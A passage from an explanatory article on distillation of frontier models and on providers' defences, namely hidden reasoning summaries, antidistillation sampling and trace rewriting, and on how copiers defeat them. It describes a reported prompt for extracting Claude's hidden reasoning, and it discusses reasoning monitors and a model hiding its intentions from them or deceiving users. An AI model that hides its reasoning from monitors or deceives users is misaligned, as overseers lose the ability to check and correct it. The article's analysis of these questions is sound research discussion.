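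Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.17 a month. At that rate, with the invented values c = 2 and g = 3, the follower is 4.6 months and 5.3 points behind. That is close to K3's position, but a developer that copied nothing and had fewer chips could be just as far behind. If the frontier moves twice as fast, the lag shrinks to 3.3 months while the gap grows to 7.7 points. A follower can therefore seem to be catching up when its lag is measured in months, even as it falls further behind in ability. Epoch AI found a similar combination in 2026, when open-weight models were on average four months but 8 points behind closed ones.

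On this view, the follower can never lead for long, and it stalls if the leaders stop releasing models or block access. No Chinese model has reached the frontier of Epoch's index, which fits this prediction, but a shortage of chips would also explain it.

The counterargument is that copied data can be a starting point, because it gives the follower's own reinforcement learning some early successes to build on. The follower also keeps the data, and a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be reused. Once the follower's own model is good enough, it can write training examples for the next one, as DeepSeek says R1 did for V3.

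K3's results provide some evidence for this reply. scaling01 reports that K3 matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for graphics chips and beat every other model in a web design ranking. A student that only imitated its teachers would be unlikely to lead any ranking. Writing code for graphics chips also suits reinforcement learning, because a program can check that the code works and measure its speed.

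The two views imply different outcomes if access ends. If followers need a steady supply of copied answers, they should fall further behind with each new generation of American models, most of all in skills the leaders have only just developed. If the copied data mainly gave them a start, they should be delayed and then improve at about their old pace, as far as their chips allow. Their remaining weaknesses would be in areas such as writing and judgement, where no program can score an attempt.

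It could take years to tell these outcomes apart. Suppose a follower has been improving by 14 points a year. If copying supplied a third of that, without it the follower would be 4.7 points below its earlier trend after one year and 9.3 below after two. A single three-month delay would put it 3.5 points below the trend, and that gap would not grow. After one year the two cases differ by only 1.2 points, much less than the uncertainty in a typical score. Epoch's range for DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, runs from 141.0 to 147.2.

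### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The most direct experiment would be for a developer to train two copies of one base model with the same method and computing power, one on answers from American models and the other on an equal number of examples from the developer's own models. The second copy's training would have to exclude everything supplied by American models, including tasks, tests and grades. The developer should compare the copies on new problems, and only after reinforcement learning, because the second copy might catch up at that stage.

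A company with the data could afford this experiment, since further training costs little compared with building the base model. Outsiders could run a similar one with an open base model and answers they had permission to use, but they would not know how closely their data resembled Moonshot's or Zhipu's. Even the company's own experiment would understate the benefit of copying if its researchers had already learned from copied traces which methods to try.

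Release dates offer an easier test, though one late model is not enough evidence. In July, before the reported delays, scaling01 projected from Zhipu's earlier progress that the company would match Mythos Preview around 31 December 2026, with a 90% range from late October to 21 April 2027. If GLM-5.5 comes out in March and reaches that level, it will still be within that range.

Comparing several developers would help more. Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models, while Zhipu has some of its own in China, so the chip rule should slow Moonshot more. Safeguards should slow both in proportion to how much each relied on the blocked models. ByteDance, whose founder reportedly barred distillation of competitors' models, could serve as a control for the safeguards' effect. If Moonshot and Zhipu slowed down after losing access while ByteDance did not, that would be evidence that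 copying had mattered, provided all three had similar access to chips during that time.

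## Hiding the reasoning and showing a summary

A student model can learn a lot from a teacher's reasoning traces, so an obvious defence is to hide the traces from customers. OpenAI has done this since its first reasoning model, and Anthropic and Google now do it too, with all three showing a summary instead. A summary gives a copier less text to work with, but experiments on small models suggest that it may still be enough to train a student.

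### What OpenAI hid in o1

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74.4% with one attempt per problem, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included several examples of the model's reasoning traces, or chains of thought, but customers would normally see only a summary written by a model.

OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding the chain of thought: user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model. It explained only the monitoring in detail. A company that can read a model's reasoning might one day find plans to manipulate a user in it. Monitoring works only if the model writes its thoughts freely, so OpenAI said it could not train the chain of thought to follow its policies or to please users. Without that training, the text might contain things OpenAI would not want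 to show customers, so it hid the text.

The announcement did not say what "competitive advantage" meant. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Willison took it to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training on reasoning it had paid to develop. OpenAI has since become more open about this motive, and its current developer documentation mentions "safeguards against distillation".

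OpenAI admitted that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it taught o1 to repeat any useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer. This helps customers, but also anyone collecting the answers to train another model.

### What customers see today

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, returned its full reasoning, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. For a few months, a copier could collect Claude's reasoning traces by asking it questions, and the NSA, CISA and FBI later listed Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled. Anthropic switched to summaries with Claude 4 in May 2025. Its *Extended thinking* documentation from the following month says summaries keep the benefits of the reasoning while "preventing misuse".

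The three companies' practices are now very similar:

| Provider | Shown by default | Available on request | Returned in unreadable form |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answer | Summary | Encrypted reasoning |
| Anthropic (newer models) | Answer | Summary | Encrypted reasoning |
| Google | Answer | Summary | Encrypted representation of the reasoning |

Anthropic's current guide, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A separate model writes the summaries. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of asking its models to write out their internal reasoning in the reply, and some of Anthropic's newer models may refuse such requests. OpenAI may require customers to verify their organisation before they can get summaries from its latest models. Google describes its practice in *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese page of its developer guide.

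Leaving the summary out by default does little to prevent distillation, because someone copying the model can turn it on like any other user. Anthropic says the main benefit is faster replies.

When an agent calls a tool, the model stops until the result arrives, and it needs its earlier reasoning to continue from the same point. The provider therefore sends the reasoning to the customer's program in a form that only the provider can decrypt, and the program sends it back with the tool's result. Google's *Thought signatures* describes the same arrangement for Gemini, and newer Gemini models reject requests that lack these encrypted signatures.

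Providers also restrict where a customer can reuse this material. OpenAI discards it if the customer moves to another model family, a less capable model or a different organisation. From GPT-6.2 on, it also discards reasoning if someone has edited the earlier conversation. Anthropic ties the encrypted reasoning of several recent models to the account that produced it, or to linked accounts. Researchers have sometimes recovered hidden reasoning despite such protections, and providers have patched flaws that allowed this.

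### What a student learns from the visible text

A good summary lets a customer follow the reasoning, and text that does this can also show a student how to solve the problem. In one example from Anthropic's guide, the customer asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary names the Euclidean algorithm and lists three divisions:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

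The answer, 21, is the last remainder before zero. Nothing that a student would need is missing.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, measured how much a student gains from such text. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For comparison, they trained another copy on questions and final answers alone. They tested the students on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

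| Training text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The models' text added 48 to 51 points over the answers alone on GSM8K, but only one to five on MATH.

Allouah and colleagues call the reasoning text from the three commercial models "traces" in one place and "summaries" in another. It was presumably summaries, since these services return nothing fuller. The paper gives no separate score for training on full traces from the same models. The closest comparison uses a different teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and whose reasoning is fully visible. After training on that model's traces, the same student scored 58.0% on GSM8K, slightly higher than after training on text from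 any of the three commercial models.

The big gain on GSM8K may have little to do with how well Claude or GPT reasons. A student model learns almost no method from bare answers, so any sound step-by-step solutions should help. Consistent with this, students trained on the outputs of three different commercial models scored within about three points of each other, and one trained on the outputs of a 7-billion-weight teacher did at least as well.

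The small gain on MATH seems more likely to come from the student's own limits than from summaries that leave out what a student needs for harder problems. Javaheri and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it scored only 12.8% and 12.0% on two tests of competition problems. They used a different training set, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but full traces did not make this student strong at math either.

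### Traces rebuilt from summaries

Allouah and colleagues tested their students right after fine-tuning. Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, as a real competitor probably would, and asked whether it still mattered that the student had never seen the full traces.

They began with a teacher whose traces they could read, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. A second model summarized the traces, and a small Llama model expanded the summaries into new traces. The new traces did not have to match the originals, as long as a student could learn from them. The student was again Llama-3.2-3B.

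| Student's training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces | 33.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Rebuilt traces | 24.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Rebuilt traces, then reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full traces, second round of both | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
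| Rebuilt traces, second round of both | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on rebuilt traces scored lower than the other student on all three tests, so hiding the reasoning would have looked modestly successful. Afterwards, the two students scored about the same on the harder tests, Minerva Math and MATH500, averaging about 22% each. Reinforcement learning alone reached 16%, so the rebuilt traces apparently gave it a better starting point.

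GSM8K is the exception. After one round, the student with rebuilt traces scored 12 points below the student with full traces and did worse than the one that had copied nothing. Javaheri and colleagues mostly leave this test out of the comparison, arguing that copiers are after difficult problems. They suspect that the training data covered easy questions poorly. A second round, on harder questions, closed the gap on GSM8K but opened one of about two points on the harder tests. Differences this small may be due to chance. MATH500 has 500 questions, so the 1.6-point lead of the rebuilt traces after the first round amounts to eight questions.

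The team also checked that the useful information came from the summaries and not from the small model that expanded them. When that model wrote traces without seeing any summaries, a student trained on those traces ended up no better on hard problems than one trained by reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning directly on the summaries raised the student's scores at first, but the advantage was gone after reinforcement learning. The gains that Allouah and colleagues measured might also have faded after reinforcement learning.

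Javaheri and colleagues repeated the experiment with the summaries customers actually get from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They had full traces for comparison from Claude and GPT-5 mini, but not from Gemini. After reinforcement learning, students trained on rebuilt traces again did about as well as those trained on full ones. On GSM8K, the rebuilt traces were better than the full ones for Claude and somewhat worse for GPT-5 mini.

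### How far the result reaches

All of these experiments are on mathematics, with students of at most 3 billion weights, and the positive result comes from a single student model. Qwen students performed the same after reinforcement learning whether they had first trained on full traces, rebuilt traces or no traces, so copying traces gave them no benefit that hiding the traces could remove. Two other small models, from the Gemma and Falcon families, performed too poorly to be useful.

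The student may also have been too weak to benefit from the full traces. Across the three tests it averaged 30.5% after learning from the 14-billion-weight Qwen teacher, but only 29.1% with full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28.8% with those from GPT-5 mini. If a much stronger teacher doesn't improve this student's results, it is not surprising that a fuller version of the same teacher's reasoning doesn't either. A second round of training did raise the student's scores, showing that it could still improve, but in that round the full traces also scored slightly higher on the harder tests.

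The short traces are another reason for caution. The training questions were so easy for Claude that its median trace was 175 tokens, about a paragraph, and a summary of that can hardly leave much out. On AIME problems o1-mini wrote roughly 10,000 tokens, and a summary would have to drop most of the wrong turns and corrections that a student could learn from. Full traces may therefore be much more useful to a company that is training a large model on hard problems.

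The accused companies' alleged behaviour suggests the same thing. If Alibaba went to the trouble of getting Claude to write out its hidden reasoning, as Anthropic says, it presumably expected to gain something the summaries did not offer. Javaheri and colleagues leave open whether summaries of large models' reasoning lose more of what matters. They think their result would also hold for agents, which reveal many intermediate steps as they work, but they did not test this.

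The evidence is good enough to conclude that showing only a summary does not make reasoning safe from copying, but it does not establish that hiding the traces is useless against a company like Alibaba or Moonshot. At the least, a copier has to process the summaries before training on them, though this takes little compute compared with reinforcement learning.

Providers could make the hidden reasoning harder to rebuild by putting less into their summaries and answers. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because honest customers need the same information. For example, a mathematician who asks for a proof wants every step, so omitting steps to hinder copiers would also make the proof less useful to her.

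### The price of hiding

OpenAI and Anthropic charge customers for every reasoning token at the output price, even if the customer sees none of them. Claude Opus 4.6 costs 25 dollars per million output tokens, so a reply with 5,000 hidden reasoning tokens and 500 visible ones costs 13.75 cents, 12.5 cents of it for the hidden reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, points out that when o1 came out, developers who paid for its reasoning did not receive even the summary.

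Hidden reasoning also makes mistakes harder to trace. If an agent deletes the wrong file, its user will want to know whether it misread the instruction, misunderstood a tool's output or decided to ignore a rule. The full trace might show which, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect why it acted. A summary is even less reliable, because a different model wrote it and may have left out the passage that explains the mistake.

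In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for Claude's reasoning in the session logs on his own computer and finding a 600-character signature but no text. His title is a little unfair, since Anthropic's documentation says that the readable version is a summary. But his complaint about access is reasonable, because the record of the agent's reasoning is on his machine and only Anthropic has the key. He adds that getting the full reasoning requires an enterprise agreement. Willison had objected for similar reasons on the day OpenAI released o1, writing that he was "not at all happy" with the decision to hide its reasoning.

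Outside researchers lose more. To learn how often a model considers deceiving its user, or notices that it is being tested, they have to look for passages that a summary could easily leave out or soften. They can study the full traces of open-weights models such as R1, but the most capable models are closed, and findings from R1 may not apply to them.

Auditors may also be unable to tell what a provider does to the text or how well it works. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note that a leak of Claude Code's source code revealed that Anthropic was summarising what its assistant wrote between tool calls. They also argue that if a provider doesn't specify what kind of attacker it tested a defence against, an auditor can't know whether the defence would hold against a more capable one. Summaries, for example, looked more protective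 before reinforcement learning than after it.

The providers' main reply is that they still monitor the reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes this monitoring as one of several layers of protection, alongside safety training and tests of behaviour. OpenAI finds it reassuring that models struggle to control what they write in their traces, because one that could might hide its intentions from the monitor.

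OpenAI's original argument is also still persuasive. If customers could read every trace, an embarrassing one could make the news and put the company under pressure to train the model to write more acceptable thoughts. The model might then behave just as badly while its reasoning looked harmless, which would make monitoring that reasoning much less useful. Summaries can also keep a model from revealing passwords and other secrets it has memorised, a smaller practical benefit that Javaheri and colleagues mention.

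These are good reasons not to show raw traces to everyone, but they are much weaker when applied to auditors and researchers, who could read the traces under a confidentiality agreement without creating the same public pressure or giving training data to a competitor. If only the company that built the model can read its reasoning, the public has to rely on that company to report what it finds, including findings that would hurt its sales.

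## Changing the outputs so that they teach less

A student model can learn even from a summary, so researchers have looked for ways to make the visible text itself worse as training material. Any such change to a model's outputs counts as antidistillation. This is difficult because customers read the same text and need it to be correct and easy to follow. Most experiments use small open models with visible reasoning traces and test them on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark.

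### Steering each word

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes which tokens the teacher chooses as it writes. The provider can't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small open model as a proxy. It measures the proxy's loss on a set of test problems, then estimates how training the proxy on each possible next token would affect that loss.

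One small training step on token w would move the proxy's weights θ by η∇log p(w), where η is the size of the step. The loss would change by

Δ(w) = ℓ(θ + η∇log p(w)) − ℓ(θ)

If Δ(w) is positive, training on the token makes the proxy worse at the test problems. The provider wants its model to write such tokens, as long as the model also gives them a reasonable probability.

Calculating Δ directly would take a run through all the test problems for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the answer. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For a tiny step, Δ(w)/η is the inner product of two gradients, that of the loss and that of log p(w). An inner product is the same in either order, so this number also measures how quickly w becomes more probable as the proxy gets worse. The provider therefore computes the loss gradient g once, makes a slightly damaged copy of the proxy with weights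 θ + εg, and compares the two:

Δ̂(w) = (log p_damaged(w) − log p_proxy(w)) / ε

Running each copy once gives the values for the whole vocabulary. The teacher then draws its next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p_teacher(w)/τ + λΔ̂(w))

where τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose the teacher has written "Eight paintings cost 60 dollars each, so we" and is choosing the next word from three candidates. This example uses invented probabilities, with ε = 0.1, τ = 1 and λ = 0.5.

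| Next word | Teacher | Proxy | Damaged proxy | Δ̂ | Teacher after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| multiply | 80% | 60% | 54% | −1.05 | 52.5% |
| add | 15% | 30% | 33% | +0.95 | 26.9% |
| guess | 5% | 10% | 13% | +2.62 | 20.6% |

Damaging the proxy makes it less likely to write "multiply", which suggests that learning "multiply" would help it. The formula multiplies that word's probability, 0.80, by exp(0.5 × −1.05), giving 0.47. The same calculation gives 0.24 for "add" and 0.19 for "guess". Dividing each of the three results by their sum gives the last column. "Multiply" is still the most likely word, but the teacher now writes "guess" four times as often as before.

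Savani and colleagues compared their method with raising the temperature, which also makes the text worse. To make the student less accurate than it was before distillation, they had to raise the temperature until the teacher solved only about 20% of the problems. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still solved 70%. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student was a Llama model, so the defence doesn't depend on guessing the student's family.

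But accuracy doesn't measure all of the damage. In a sample from a setting where the teacher scored 82%, the reasoning reads normally apart from slips such as "1000 minus 95". In one from a 71% setting, the reasoning repeats the word "fiber" and includes a claim that the model only handles XML-RPC requests, yet the final answer is right. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call this combination of correct answers and incoherent reasoning "anti-distillation hacking" in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*. Customers who only want the answer may not mind, but those who need to check the reasoning can no longer do so.

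### Mixing in a weaker model

Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper defence, which they call a product of experts. It multiplies the teacher's probabilities by the proxy's, with a weight γ between 0 and 1:

p(w) ∝ p_teacher(w)^(1−γ) × p_proxy(w)^γ

With γ = 0.65, the probabilities in the example become 67.9% for "multiply", 24.1% for "add" and 8.0% for "guess". The teacher's output moves towards what a weaker model would have written. Since both models usually assign nonsense a low probability, the text stays more readable. The method also needs only one run of the proxy per token and no damaged copy.

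Allouah and colleagues tested both defences with a teacher of 7 billion weights and a proxy and a student of 3 billion each. The last column compares how long the teacher took to write its answers with each defence and without one.

| Test | Defence | Teacher | Student | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | 57% | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 2.93 |
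| GSM8K | Product of experts | 81.6% | 39% | 1.64 |
| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15% | 1.00 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9% | 3.85 |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60.1% | 9% | 2.33 |

The extra time would be proportionally smaller for a frontier model, because a proxy with 3 billion weights takes little compute to run beside it. But the product of experts suppresses the words on which the teacher is far more confident than the proxy. With a frontier teacher and a tiny proxy, that could remove much of what customers pay for.

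Antidistillation sampling is also sensitive to its settings. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the proxy with one half the size and left the sampling strength, λ, unchanged, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 21%. They had to roughly halve λ to bring it back to 82%.

Dao and colleagues use the proxy only during training, so they don't have to run it for every customer. They add a small adapter to the teacher and train it to shift the teacher's probabilities in a similar way. They report that accuracy stays close to the original and that imitation is much less successful. Their method assumes that the copier trains on the traces by ordinary fine-tuning.

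### Rewriting the finished trace

A provider can also let the teacher write normally and have another model edit its output. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rewrite the traces of a teacher with 7 billion weights. Their simplest instruction was to make the trace unhelpful for distillation while keeping the final answer correct.

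To find a better instruction, they had another model propose candidates and scored each one by how much it hurt three small proxy students. The winner tells the rewriter to use an "esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon". On GSM8K, it had a drastic effect:

| Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Answers without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
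| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the much larger rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. A frontier developer has no stronger model to rewrite its outputs, so the tests with a rewriter no larger than the teacher are more relevant. When the 7-billion-weight teacher rewrote its own traces, its accuracy barely changed, and the larger Llama student's accuracy fell to 30.2%. When gpt-oss-120b was both teacher and rewriter, the teacher again lost almost no accuracy, and the student's fell from 54.5% to 19.9%.

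The rewriter that produced these results, which look far better than those of the other defences, had mostly deleted the reasoning. Allouah and colleagues examined the 5,231 GSM8K traces that Ma's team had published and found that rewriting had cut the median length from 240 words to two. The deletion would explain why students trained on the rewritten traces did only slightly better than students trained on bare answers. It also fits another experiment by Ma's team, in which the teacher used the obscure vocabulary from the start and its traces taught students almost as well as normal ones.

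On MATH, the rewriter may have kept more of the reasoning. A model rated 150 rewritten MATH solutions 3.83 out of 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability, compared with 4.01 for the originals. The Qwen student's score on that test still fell from 44.2% to 13.7%. Ma and colleagues also tried paraphrasing the rewritten traces and giving more weight to their informative steps. Both made the student worse, though neither technique can restore reasoning that the rewriter has removed.

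Ma and colleagues don't report running times. The provider has to pay for a second model to read each trace and write a new one, and the customer has to wait until the original trace is finished. A two-word rewrite takes little computation, but a readable one of normal length could take about as much as the original.

### The game between teacher and student

The students in these tables trained on every trace equally. Allouah and colleagues call such students passive and doubt that a real copier would be so careless. They describe the contest as a game in which the teacher moves first and the student responds.

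The teacher starts with its original distribution over answers, p_orig, and releases an altered one, p_rel. Its budget limits the average divergence between them, D(p_rel ‖ p_orig), so that customers still get good answers. The student then reweights the released answers, which produces an effective training distribution, p_eff. Its budget limits D(p_eff ‖ p_rel), because it can only select from what it received. A passive student has a budget of zero, so it trains on the answers as released.

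Each example also has a value, v, which measures how much training on it helps the student. One estimate of v is how much a small training step on the example would lower the student's loss on the problems it is being trained to solve. This is the quantity Δ from antidistillation sampling with the sign reversed. The student's objective is to maximise the average value of its training data, and the teacher's is to minimise that maximum.

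If the other side's choice is fixed, each side has a simple best response:

student: p_eff ∝ p_rel × exp(ηv)

teacher: p_rel ∝ p_orig × exp(−λv)

Here η and λ depend on the budgets. The student can raise the average value of its examples by moving weight from the less useful ones to the more useful ones, though it can't improve the examples themselves. Without a limit, it would put all the weight on the best examples and have almost nothing to train on. The budget limits how far the weights can depart from equal, and exponential weights give the highest average value within that limit. With η = 0.5, an example with a value of 2 gets about seven times the weight of one with a value of −2.

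The teacher does the reverse and lowers the probability of answers that are useful for training a student. Antidistillation sampling approximates this response. Measuring an answer's value as log p_teacher − log p_proxy takes less compute and turns the teacher's formula into the product of experts, the weighted product given earlier.

Applying the student's formula after the teacher's gives p_orig × exp((η − λ)v). If both measure value the same way and η equals λ, the student undoes the defence completely. In practice it can't quite do this, because it has only a finite number of answers and can't give weight to answers the teacher never produced.

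In the experiments, the adaptive student scored each trace against a separate set of problems with known answers and weighted it by that score. For example, a trace that kept repeating the word "raiding" got a low weight. On GSM8K, this weighting raised the student's accuracy from 34% to 52% under antidistillation sampling and from 39% to 49% under the product of experts. Antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's accuracy by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only about five, and it lowered the teacher's by five. On MATH, weighting raised accuracy from 9% to 13% under either defence, close to the 15% that adaptive students reached with no defence.

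Removing traces with repeated words or unexpected scripts recovered only three to five points on GSM8K, much less than the weighting did, so the weighting does more than discard visibly faulty traces. Allouah and colleagues consider their results a lower limit on what a copier could regain, because their student sent no further requests and rewrote none of the traces.

### What it means to break a defence

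A provider can make a defence look more effective by assuming a weaker copier. Libon and colleagues make that assumption explicit by specifying three limits on the copier. The query budget is the number of requests it can send, and the data budget is the number of different prompts it has. The interface profile is what the service lets a customer do and see, such as setting the temperature or reading token probabilities. Anything the copier does on its own machines doesn't count against these limits, because the provider can't prevent it.

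One test applied antidistillation sampling to 5,231 GSM8K questions, at strengths where the teacher still solved at least 70%. With one request per question, deleting repeated passages from the traces recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. At every strength tested, training on the cleaned traces made the student more accurate than it was before distillation.

A copier that can make twice as many requests as it has questions can ask again whenever an answer is wrong. Retrying almost fully restored the student's accuracy at the three weakest settings. Allowing extra requests is a modest assumption, because honest customers also have to retry when a defence spoils their answers. If each attempt succeeds 70% of the time, a customer needs an average of 1.43 requests per correct answer. When Libon and colleagues gave the copier the same allowance as an honest customer, the student's accuracy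 again recovered almost completely at the stronger settings.

Some services let a customer write the beginning of the model's reply, a feature called prefill. Starting every reply with the word "First" added about five more points to the student's accuracy. DeepSeek's API supports prefill, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The same defence could therefore work better on one company's service than on another's.

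These attacks are simple and were tested against only one defence on one set of easy questions, but they show that its original evaluation was too generous. Libon and colleagues worry that policymakers and lawyers will rely on such evaluations, and that an overrated defence could do more harm than having no defence by discouraging work on better ones.

### After reinforcement learning

A copier can also train the student further with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues tested this after applying antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. They tested all three strengths on a Qwen student with 0.5 billion weights and the two milder ones on a Llama student with 3 billion. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

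| Training data | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copied traces | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Traces without a defence | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Teacher loses 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Teacher loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Teacher loses 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

For the Qwen student, the two milder settings clearly worked before reinforcement learning but made no difference afterwards. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect, but it removed 86% of the model's accuracy, and no provider could sell such a model. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much.

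This result is weaker than it looks. Copying without a defence left the Qwen student only 0.3 points ahead of reinforcement learning alone, so a defence had almost no gain to prevent. The harder Minerva Math test is more informative because copying added about two and a half points there. The student kept nearly all of that gain at both milder settings.

The Llama student is closer to a real copier, since it belongs to a different family from its teacher and gained 3.6 points from undefended traces. The defence still worked after reinforcement learning, as Llama students trained on altered traces did worse than the one that had copied nothing. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may have had a worse teacher, but a provider would still count that as success. However, the students trained on the traces as they came, without the cleaning or reweighting that helped in the other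 studies.

The experiments suggest that reinforcement learning sometimes removes the effect of antidistillation sampling and sometimes doesn't. The teacher's loss of accuracy is more consistent. With the Llama student, settings weaker than those in the table left the student's accuracy unchanged even before reinforcement learning. The defence began to have an effect only when the teacher had lost about a tenth of its accuracy.

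### Text that teaches a customer also teaches a student

As with summaries, text that explains a solution well to a customer also teaches it to a student model, so antidistillation can only exploit differences in how the two use the text. For example, a person skips a stray sentence of nonsense, while a passive student learns from every word of it. But the copier can remove that difference by cleaning the text before training, and more obvious damage is easier to clean up.

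Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, try to make the damage harder to notice. They delete a few influential sentences from each finished trace, starting with those in which the model plans, expresses doubt or checks itself, but keep the calculations and the final answer. They report that this consistently hinders student models while leaving the trace readable. A customer may not miss "Wait, I made a mistake", but a student needs such examples to learn when to go back. However, people who check a model's work may want those sentences. A copier could also have a small model fill the gaps, as Javaheri and colleagues did with summaries.

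Milder changes to the outputs seem to protect less against distillation. An earlier method by Ding and colleagues removes the model's remarks to itself and puts conclusions before the steps that lead to them. According to Ma and colleagues, this method preserves the meaning better than other defences but does little to stop distillation.

Customers can also switch to a competing model that gives better explanations. Javaheri and colleagues therefore expect broad defences of this kind to fail commercially as well as technically. They see a better case for restricting particular subjects. For instance, Claude Fable 5 refuses cybersecurity requests, which reportedly stopped a competitor from copying its skills in that field. Most customers lose little because they never ask for such help.

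### Altering answers only for suspected copiers

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to alter their answers subtly for customers they suspect of copying. Other customers would be unaffected, so a provider could use a stronger defence than it could impose on everyone. Providers have already experimented with misleading content. According to Libon and colleagues, the Claude Code leak showed that Anthropic's API silently added made-up tool definitions to the program's instructions, presumably to mislead any student model trained on them.

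Keeping the alterations both subtle and effective is difficult. In the experiments, mild alterations often had no effect on the student, and those that did were often visible. A copier can look for alterations by checking answers against a key, or by sending the same question through an account the provider doesn't suspect and comparing the replies.

The advice also depends on the provider suspecting the right customers. Because copiers are rare, even an accurate detection system would flag many honest customers. Suppose 1,000 of a provider's million customers are copiers, and its system flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. The provider would then alter the answers it gives to 900 copiers and 9,990 honest customers.

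The honest customers most at risk are those who send many similar questions, such as researchers who test models or companies that process documents. At the strength Allouah and colleagues used on GSM8K, antidistillation sampling would give them about five more wrong answers per hundred. A researcher might publish scores that are too low, and a company might act on a wrong figure. People who use a proxy service just to reach Claude could suffer too, because they share accounts with copiers.

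Customers can complain or go elsewhere if they are refused an answer or their account is blocked, but they get no warning when answers are subtly altered, so they keep paying for the service. The errors could also harm people who never dealt with the provider, since a copier might release a student model that had learned them.

A provider could limit these harms by altering answers only where it has strong evidence of copying, but with that evidence it could also close the account. The best argument for altering the answers instead is that a copier that loses one account opens another, but wastes money on bad data if it doesn't notice the change. That works only if the copier trains on the answers without checking them, and DeepSeek's published method for its own models already includes removing wrong and unreadable answers.

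## Detecting the copying, restricting access and using the law

If a provider can't make its answers useless to copiers, it can try to keep copiers from getting them. It first has to identify the copiers, which it can rarely do from a single request. Anthropic gives an example, based on prompts it saw in distillation campaigns, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete, transparent reasoning. A company analysing its own sales figures might send the same prompt. The sign of copying is that variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

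### Signals in the traffic

Providers therefore look for groups of accounts. They can link accounts that share a payment card or registration details, or whose prompts follow one template, and then examine the group's combined traffic. The table lists signals that Anthropic and the NSA, CISA and FBI have named, along with examples of honest customers who might produce them.

| Signal | Honest customer who might show it |
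|---|---|
| Thousands of similar prompts on one topic | A company sorting insurance claims |
| Similar registration and payment details | An employer paying for its staff's accounts |
| Many accounts active at the same moments | A research group running jobs overnight |
| A new account that immediately reaches its usage limit | A programmer who subscribed to finish a project |
| Frequent switching between models | A developer choosing which model to buy |

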